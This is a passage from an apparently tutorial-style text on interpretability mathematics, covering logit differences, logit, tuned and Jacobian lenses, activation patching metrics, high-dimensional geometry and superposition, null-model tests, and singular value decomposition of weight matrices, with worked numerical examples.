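If an intervention raises the logit of " Paris" from 5 to 6, the probabilities become 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The cross-entropy of the old and new distributions is 0.486 nats, so the KL divergence from old to new is 0.486 − 0.441 = 0.045. From new to old it is 0.034. KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the distributions are identical, but it isn't a true distance because the order matters. (t-SNE also minimises a KL divergence, between two sets of neighbour probabilities.)

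Perplexity in language modelling is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 15.66 corresponds to an average loss of 2.75 nats.

### Logit differences are log-odds

The difference between two logits does have a fixed meaning. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the total, which leaves

z_Paris − z_Rome = ln(p_Paris / p_Rome)

Here the difference is 2, so " Paris" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as " Rome". The right-hand side is the log-odds of one token against the other. A token also has log-odds against all the others together, ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising its logit by 1 raises these log-odds by exactly 1, from 1.87 to 2.87 for " Paris".

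When a token's probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in its logit can barely change the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by 0.01 nats, but its logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed.

### Splitting a logit difference among the layers

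The final residual vector x is a sum of outputs from earlier parts of the model, and so is a logit difference, provided the final normalisation divides by a fixed number. Let d be the unembedding column of " Paris" minus that of " Rome", and let s be the divisor. If x = c₁ + c₂ + … , then

z_Paris − z_Rome = (x · d) / s = (c₁ · d) / s + (c₂ · d) / s + …

This is direct logit attribution. (With LayerNorm, d also absorbs the mean subtraction and the learned scale, and the learned shift adds a constant.)

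For example, take a two-dimensional model with RMSNorm and d = (1, 3):

| Component | Output c | c · d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 7 | 1.4 |
| Attention head | (5, 1) | 8 | 1.6 |
| MLP | (1, −2) | −5 | −1.0 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 10 | 2.0 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is √(50/2) = 5, so we divide every dot product by 5. The head favours " Paris" and the MLP favours " Rome".

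Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logit differences are a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but not 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability depends on what the other components have done.

Attribution does not predict what happens when a component is missing. Removing the head from the toy model lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1.41, rather than to the 0.4 implied by the table, because the divisor also shrinks, to the root mean square of the remaining vector (2, 0), which is 1.41. In a real model, removing one component among 158 should change the divisor much less, but the outputs of later layers can also change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components restored about 70% of what an ablation had removed. Attribution also omits indirect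 effects, such as a head supplying information that a later MLP uses.

### The logit lens

Stopping the sum early gives the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual vector h after some middle layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to it:

lens logits = norm(h) W_U

This treats all the remaining layers as if they added nothing. In the toy model, the vector after the head is (6, 3), with a root mean square of 4.74, so the lens gives a logit difference of 15 / 4.74 ≈ 3.16. (Attribution up to the same point gives 3.0, because it uses the final divisor.)

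In GPT-2, the logit lens's predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens works less well in other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits.

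Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. The lens leaves out what the later layers add, which may be far from zero on average. The model may also represent the same feature by different directions at different layers, while the unembedding fits only the last layer. The lack of a privileged basis, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives as the reason for the second problem, can't be the whole explanation, because rotating the entire stream rotates the unembedding with it and leaves the lens's output unchanged. The way a feature is represented has to change from layer to layer.

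Early readouts can also look meaningful by accident. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the lens's top tokens in early layers were outside the 1,000 most common tokens. The likely reason is that nearly all of the vocabulary is outside that group, so even a meaningless readout would usually produce such a token.

### Learning a correction

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens addresses both causes by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

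tuned lens logits = norm(hA + b) W_U

A and b start as the identity matrix and zero. Training changes only these two, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. For GPT-2 Small, A has about 590,000 entries, against 38.6 million for a separate unembedding at each layer. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the models tested, and far less bias. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports a similar gain, with decoding accuracy in the middle layers rising from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

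But a lens trained to predict the output may not show how the model gets there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the model and never put "Mars" first. They also found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in roughly the first third of the layers came entirely from b, which is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether training had biased its tuned lenses in early layers and concluded that it had not, so the problem may vary between models.

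### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' alternative starts from the model's response to small changes. The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of its slopes there, with one row per input and one column per output when vectors are rows. It gives the best linear approximation near that point:

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + δJ

Take f(x, y) = (x², xy) at (3, 2), where the output is (9, 6). The Jacobian there has rows (6, 0) and (2, 3). For a step of (0.1, 0), it predicts a change of (0.6, 0.2), and the true change is (0.61, 0.2). For a step of (1, 0), it predicts (6, 2), and the true change is (7, 2), so the approximation is worse for the larger step.

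For the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, f is the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change to the activation at one position affects the residual stream near the output, at that position and all later ones. They average these Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer:

J-lens logits = norm(hJ) W_U

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Averaging is meant to separate an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to output from its effect in one context. On the "red" prompt, the J-lens's top tokens were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but below 58% depth it produced only fragments.

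Across six groups of such prompts, the J-lens recovered the intermediate words best, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of the groups. On the multi-step factual prompts, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the matching direction from either of the other lenses. This result is stronger than the first because it tests whether the model uses the direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage, since they did not design it for that. None of the lenses gave readable results in the first third of the layers.

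*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the early failures. If activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line fit to the rest of the network. Otherwise the two can differ. For f(h) = h³ with h drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the best-fit slope are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fit line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and has a slope of 1. Activations with outlier coordinates are far from normal, and early layers have more nonlinear computation ahead of them. Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error shrank towards the output in Qwen3-8B. Their formula for the total error is doubtful because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in a matrix, and the two have different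 units.

Results outside Anthropic are mixed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied the lenses to image patches fed into language models and tested whether they could distinguish dogs from cats. In one model, the J-lens distinguished them from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models, the J-lens was weak and the logit lens did better in late layers. The method is still changing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a successor, the J++-lens, which estimates the matrix differently.

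The logit lens takes little compute and is a sensible first tool for looking at later layers. Where it fails, the J-lens is worth trying. With either lens, a word in the readout is only a hypothesis about what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model uses may never rank near the top.

### Measuring the effect of an intervention

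Activation patching is a common way to test such a hypothesis. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the prediction moves from " Rome" towards " Paris", that activation carries information relevant to the difference between the prompts.

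How far it moves depends on the measure. The table applies some changes to the logits 5, 3 and 1 from before:

| Change | Probability of " Paris" | Logit difference, " Paris" − " Rome" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 2 | 0 |
| " Paris" up by 1 | 0.947 | 3 | 0.045 |
| " Paris" down by 1 | 0.705 | 1 | 0.073 |
| " Paris" and " Rome" up by 1 | 0.876 | 2 | 0.006 |
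| " London" up by 4 | 0.468 | 2 | 0.552 |

KL divergence measures any change in the output distribution, but it doesn't show whether the change made " Paris" more likely. The logit difference stays the same when both answers' logits shift equally, which is useful for excluding a head that merely boosts all city names. But it also doesn't reflect the rise of " London", which nearly halves the probability of " Paris".

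Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case in GPT-2 Small where the choice of metric changed which attention heads were detected. The model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with " Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the correct name less likely. In the corrupted prompts, which replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of " Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for probability meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. Both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference or KL divergence. When a harsher corruption cut the probability to 0.0005, both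 heads went undetected using probability but were still detected using logit difference.

The choice of measure can also change where a model seems to store facts. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Logit difference therefore gives much weaker support to an influential earlier claim that factual recall happens mainly at the last subject token.

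Logit difference can mislead too. Suppose the clean run has logits of 5 for " Paris" and 3 for " Rome", the corrupted run swaps them, " London" stays at 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability in both runs. Researchers usually rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. A patch that broke the model, making all 50,257 tokens equally likely, would change the difference from −2 to 0 and score 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour. But the probability of " Paris" would have fallen from 0.117 to 0.00002, and the KL divergence from the clean output would have risen from 1.5 to about 10.4 nats.

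A similar problem affects circuits, the sets of components that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones might therefore appear complete. KL divergence penalises all departures from the full model's output, even those that may be unrelated to the behaviour under study.

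Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since they take little extra compute once the model has run, and trust logit difference most when the results conflict. Logit difference is the best of these measures for finding candidate components. The log-probability of each answer shows whether a patch made the right answer more likely or only made the wrong one less likely. KL divergence is better suited to testing whether a finished circuit reproduces the model's full output distribution.

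## How random vectors behave in high dimensions

When researchers find a direction, they often check whether it resembles directions they already know, usually by computing the cosine between them. Even unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly 0, so researchers need the cosines between random vectors as a baseline.

### The cosine of two random directions

Pick two directions in d dimensions at random, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space does not change their cosine, so we can rotate it until the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a variance of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d. (*A short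 survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives 1/√d as the expected value of the cosine, but it is the typical size once we ignore the sign.)

In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2 7B, the standard deviation is 1/64 ≈ 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from 0. The probability that a random cosine is at least ε away from 0 is at most

2 exp(−dε²/2)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. For ε = 0.1 this is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, or one pair in about 390 million. *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) has a slightly weaker version with 4 in place of 2, which hardly matters at this scale.

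The same cosine is much less unusual in GPT-2 Small. With 768 dimensions, it is only 2.8 standard deviations from 0, and about one random pair in 180 would have a cosine at least that far from 0. Searching many vectors for the closest match makes a high cosine even more likely by chance. If all 50,257 token embeddings were random, the closest one to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. A researcher who reports the token nearest to a direction should therefore compare its cosine with those of the nearest tokens to random directions, not with the average cosine.

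### Distances between random points

Distances between random points also become nearly equal as the dimension d grows. If the coordinates of two points are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 2d. Its standard deviation is 2√(2d), which is √(2/d) of the average. In two dimensions the standard deviation equals the average, but in 2,000 dimensions it is only 3.2% of the average. Typical distances in 2,000 dimensions are about 63, with a standard deviation of about 1.

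A point's nearest neighbour is then barely closer than its farthest, but t-SNE and UMAP still pick neighbours and plot them. Distances between real activations usually vary more, because much of the activations' variance lies along relatively few directions. If 20 directions shared all the variance equally, the spread would be √(2/20), or 32%.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

Many more than d directions can fit into d dimensions if their cosines need only be small rather than exactly 0. The proof uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that some pair has a cosine beyond ±ε is less than

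(N²/2) × 2 exp(−dε²/2) = N² exp(−dε²/2)

When N = exp(dε²/4), the right-hand side is 1. The probability of failure is below 1, so at least one set of N directions has all its cosines within ±ε. A random set with a tenth as many directions would succeed at least 99% of the time.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Directions guaranteed, cosines within ±0.1 | Directions guaranteed, cosines within ±0.2 |
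|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 6 | 2,164 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 784 million | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The first entry is uninformative because it is below 768, the number of exactly orthogonal directions in GPT-2 Small's space. The formula gives only a minimum, and its exponential growth starts to help once dε² is fairly large.

Interpretability papers often cite a related result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It guarantees that for any n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, some linear map takes the points into a space with on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions while changing every distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many the points started in. Applying the lemma to n orthogonal unit vectors, which are all √2 apart, gives n nearly orthogonal vectors in the smaller space.

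*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settles how many dimensions are necessary in the worst case. Up to a constant factor, the number is the smallest of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε², and nonlinear maps can't improve on this.

The constant factor matters in practice. One common version of the lemma guarantees that n points can be projected into 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) dimensions with squared distances preserved to within a relative error of ε. For 1,000 points and a 10% error, that is 5,921 dimensions, even though 1,000 points always fit in 999. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a two-dimensional projection will preserve the distances between them.

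A model may not be able to use many nearly orthogonal directions at once, because the small overlaps between them can add up. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1, and each has a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with some other direction. If the signs are random, their combined effect along that direction is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the effect of a feature that is actually active there. Packing in many features is therefore only practical if few of them are active together.

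### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is that neural networks do pack features this way, using more feature directions than they have dimensions and tolerating the interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do it. Their networks compressed n features into m dimensions and then tried to recover them:

h = xW

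x′ = ReLU(hWᵀ + b)

Row i of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the synthetic data, each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error of the recovered features, with more weight on the more important ones.

For example, a network can represent two features in one dimension by giving them the directions 1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which are the correct values. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. When each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are active, and the outputs wrong, on only 1% of inputs.

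With five features in two dimensions, the learned arrangement depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes between not representing a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension were abrupt. Without ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

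The directions in these arrangements are not close to orthogonal. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the others −0.81. Nor did the number of features learned grow exponentially. In networks with many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions only doubled it. The exponential count shows how many directions could fit, but doesn't predict how many a network will learn to use. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which findings would carry over to real networks.

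Language models obviously have superposition if we count each token's identity as a feature. GPT-2 Small's embeddings, for example, represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for more abstract features in the middle layers, and how the model arranges them.

Most of the evidence there comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a list that is usually much longer than the number of dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) wrongly infers that the features must be nearly orthogonal from the fact that SAEs find more features than dimensions. A thousand directions can all lie in one plane, where most pairs are far from orthogonal. The researcher also chooses the length of the list, so it can't show how many features the model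 has.

Other recent work suggests that models don't arrange related features to be orthogonal. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features in ways that encode their relationships, and reports support from a fairly small set of features that people had rated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that the arrangement of month features matched how often they were active together. Interference between such features is less harmful, since a weak false signal for one month when another is active may even be useful. Superposition remains a plausible account of how models store many features, but near-orthogonality is a better default assumption for unrelated features than for related ones.

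### Are features directions at all?

The toy networks assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three versions of it:

- **Subspace:** the difference between "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between "queen" and "king".
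- **Measurement:** a linear function of the activation predicts the feature, for example whether the next word will be French.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes that feature and leaves others alone.

The direction that best detects a feature can be very different from the direction that represents it, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. Suppose a model represents two features by (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are nearly parallel. The vector (1, −10) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it detects the first feature perfectly, but its cosine with (1, 0) is only about 0.1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that such cases are possible in general, and that they disappear if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. A low cosine between a detector and a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that they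 concern different features.

Park and colleagues also question whether the ordinary dot product is the right way to compare directions. The logits depend only on dot products between the final vector x and the unembedding vectors. Take two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let x = (2, 3), so the logits are 2 and 3. Now change the second unembedding vector to (1, 1) and x to (2, 1). The logits are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the two tokens has gone from 0 to 0.71. Any invertible matrix can reshape the unembedding vectors like this, as long as the final vectors change to compensate. The training objective does not distinguish between the two versions, so it doesn't determine the cosine. (Normalisation and the training algorithm may still favour some versions over others.)

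*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Cosines are meaningful if only rotations count as harmless changes, but not if multiplying by any invertible matrix does too.

As a replacement, Park and colleagues propose a dot product that makes two concepts orthogonal whenever they can vary freely, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". For unembedding vectors u and v it is

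u C⁻¹ vᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. This amounts to whitening the vectors, that is, rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction, and then taking an ordinary dot product. The formula also involves a free choice that Park and colleagues made for convenience.

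They tested 27 concepts in Llama-2 7B, using pairs of words that differ in one respect. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new dot product. Steering also worked as predicted. A large enough push in the male-to-female direction changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". These results cover only the last layer and concepts that single tokens can express.

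The orthogonality result was weak evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a reply to this paper and its follow-up, repeated the follow-up's analysis with categories made of random words. After whitening, these categories looked orthogonal too, and so did concepts in an untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. This criticism applies less to the alignment and steering results, because the alignment test already included random word pairs as a baseline and random directions would not make "queen" the top prediction.

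Some features need more than one direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* cites work in which language models represent integers along a helix. Months arranged in a circle are a simpler case. A direction that separates April from October gives January and July the same value, so separating those two requires a second direction. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined, because each month still has its own direction within the plane.

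Finding the right direction is also difficult. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other features that happen to occur in them. If the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, the "French" direction may partly be a direction for men.

### Real activations are not evenly spread

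The 1/√d baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations break this assumption. They have a large shared mean, because layers add some of the same components, including their learned biases, to the residual stream whatever the text. A few outlier coordinates can also be far larger than the rest, as in models trained with Adam.

A shared mean can produce large cosines between unrelated activations. Suppose each activation in 4,096 dimensions is the sum of a random vector of length 64 and a shared mean, also of length 64. The random vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the mean, so the dot product of two activations is about 64² = 4,096. Each activation has a squared length of about 8,192, so their cosine is about 0.5. Cosines between independent random vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/64, so the shared mean alone raises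 the cosine to about 32 standard deviations above that baseline.

Subtracting the mean from every activation (centring) solves this problem but not the second one. If one coordinate is 64 or −64 at random and the others are standard normal, the mean is already 0, but the cosine of two activations is still about 0.5 when the signs match and −0.5 when they don't.

Feature directions are unevenly distributed too. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE features cluster more than random ones would, and that their variance falls off steeply from one principal direction to the next, especially in the middle layers. A better baseline therefore comes from the model. For activations, it is the cosine between randomly chosen pairs from the same layer. For a direction estimated from labelled examples, it is the cosine that the same procedure gives with shuffled labels.

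### Testing an interpretation against random models

A null model extends this idea from cosines to whole analyses. The researcher runs the same method on a system that lacks the structure and checks whether the result differs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis involved many statistical tests and did not correct for how many there were.

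The paper reproduces this error with BERT. It runs 300 film reviews through a copy with random weights and looks for principal components that correlate with whether the review is positive. Several pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which noise alone passes in 5 tests out of 100 on average. The error is easy to fix by using a stricter threshold when there are more tests.

Probes are a harder case. A probe is a simple classifier, here a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. The paper compares the probe's score on the real model with its scores on B random models:

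p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random models the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the final layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the random versions.

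Random networks do so well because they preserve much of their input. Random embeddings give different words nearly orthogonal vectors, and random matrices tend to roughly preserve distances, much as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so a probe can still learn that reviews containing "terrible" are negative. The sentiment result therefore gives no good evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks that information.

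The choice of null model determines what a test can show. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the Pythia test, isolates what the layers contribute. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by memorising. A random rotation of the activations, which the paper also suggests, would not help test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe could learn rotated weights and score the same. Rotation is better suited to testing claims about individual coordinates.

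SAEs have done little better than similar baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested versions in which either the feature directions or their pattern of activation stayed random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. These results weaken the argument for superposition that rests on SAEs finding interpretable features, though they don't refute superposition itself.

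Even when an explanation beats a null model, other explanations may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node leaves every output correct, so the other node seems to explain the behaviour alone. But setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network uses both.

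## Singular value decomposition and the weights

Probes and SAEs find directions by studying activations, so their results depend on which texts a researcher runs through the model. Singular value decomposition (SVD) produces a list of candidate directions from a weight matrix alone. It splits the matrix into simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. It is unclear whether models use those parts separately.

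### Rotate, stretch, rotate

Let M be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If we apply M to every vector of length 1, the inputs form a circle and the outputs form an ellipse. The longest outputs have length √45 ≈ 6.71 and the shortest have length √5 ≈ 2.24. These two lengths are the singular values of M, and each one belongs to a pair of directions called singular vectors:

| Input direction | Singular value | Output direction |
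|---|---|---|
| (1, 3)/√10 | √45 ≈ 6.71 | (1, 1)/√2 |
| (3, −1)/√10 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (1, −1)/√2 |

For example, (1, 3)M = (3, 0) + (12, 15) = (15, 15), which points along (1, 1) and is √45 times as long as (1, 3). The two input directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the two output directions. Every matrix has a decomposition like this, written

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are the input directions, the columns of V are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal, largest first. Applying M to the vector x = (1, 0) then takes three steps:

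1. Rotate: xU gives the amount of each input direction in x, which is 0.316 and 0.949.
2. Stretch: multiplying by the singular values gives 2.12 and 2.12.
3. Rotate again: these are the amounts of the two output directions, so the result is 2.12 × (0.707, 0.707) + 2.12 × (0.707, −0.707) = (3, 0).

Either rotation may include a reflection. For interpretability, it helps to pair each input direction with its output direction. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes a matrix as projecting an input vector onto the input directions and using the results as coefficients for the output directions.

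In the column convention, the same matrix has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as its input directions and the other pair as its output directions. "Left singular vectors" can therefore refer to input directions in one paper and output directions in another, and so can "right singular vectors". For a 768 × 3,072 MLP matrix, the reader can tell the two sets apart by length, because only the singular vectors with 768 entries can belong to the residual stream. An OV matrix is square, so its singular vectors all have the same length and the reader has to check the convention.

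The eigenvalues of M are 3 and 5, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (2, 1). The eigenvalues don't show that M can stretch a vector by a factor of 6.71, and the eigenvectors are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.89. Eigenvectors suit questions about copying, where the output should resemble the input, while SVD suits the more general question of which inputs a matrix responds to and what outputs it produces. SVD also works for matrices that aren't square. The input directions of M are the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values, 45 and 5.

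### The best approximation of a given rank

SVD also writes M as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each singular value. The first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The squared entries of M add up to 50. Those of the first matrix add up to 45 and those of the second to 5, so keeping only the first preserves 90% of the squared norm.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to M. More generally, the sum of the k largest terms is the best approximation of rank k, and its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. Setting the first row of M to zero also leaves a rank-one matrix, but it preserves only 41/50, or 82%, of the squared Frobenius norm.

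"Best" here means closest to M in its entries, which amounts to assuming that inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Suppose the activations that reach M all lie along (3, −1). The rank-one approximation then always outputs zero, since 3 × 1.5 − 4.5 = 0, so it captures none of M's behaviour on these inputs even though it preserves 90% of the matrix.

One use of SVD is to find what fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) changed in a model. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and keeps only the largest singular term of each difference. On AuditBench, a set of models for testing audits, the method succeeded 85–98% of the time when the models had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, when they had learned it from transcripts. The author's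 explanation is that different kinds of training change the weights in differently shaped ways.

### When singular vectors are arbitrary

The sign of a singular vector has no meaning. Reversing both (1, 3)/√10 and (1, 1)/√2 leaves their product, and therefore M, unchanged. Software picks one of the two versions arbitrarily, so a researcher who looks only at the positive end of a direction may miss half of what it does.

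Singular vectors are even less constrained when two singular values are equal. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) stretches every vector by a factor of 5, so any two orthogonal directions can serve as its input directions. SVD determines the plane they lie in but not the directions within it.

Singular vectors are also unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (5.01, 0) and (0, 4.99) has singular values 5.01 and 4.99 and singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix with rows (5, 0.01) and (0.01, 5) has the same singular values, but its singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Changing each entry by 0.01 rotates the singular vectors by 45 degrees. One can check for this by adding a little random noise to a weight matrix and seeing whether its singular vectors move. If they do, only the subspace they span is worth interpreting.

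### The spectrum of pure noise

A random matrix has large and small singular values as well, so a researcher needs to know how much they vary by chance. Take n samples of d independent variables, each with variance 1. The true variance is the same in every direction, but the variances measured in a finite sample are not. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution when n and d are both large. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix fill the range from

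(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

When d/n = 1/4, the measured variances range from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest, even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

The same law applies to weights. Each covariance eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n, so the singular values lie between √n − √d and √n + √d, with both bounds multiplied by the standard deviation of the entries. The first MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small is 768 × 3,072, so d/n is again 1/4. If its entries were random with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values would run from about 0.55 to 1.66. Values above this range suggest directions that training has strengthened, and values below it suggest directions it has weakened.

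An OV matrix needs a different baseline because it is the product of two matrices. For random 768 × 64 matrices, the largest singular value is about 1.8 times the smallest, so the 64 non-zero singular values of the product lie within a factor of about 3.3 of each other. A head whose singular values decline slowly isn't necessarily using all 64 dimensions, since the singular values of an untrained head also decline slowly.

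### Reading singular vectors as lists of tokens

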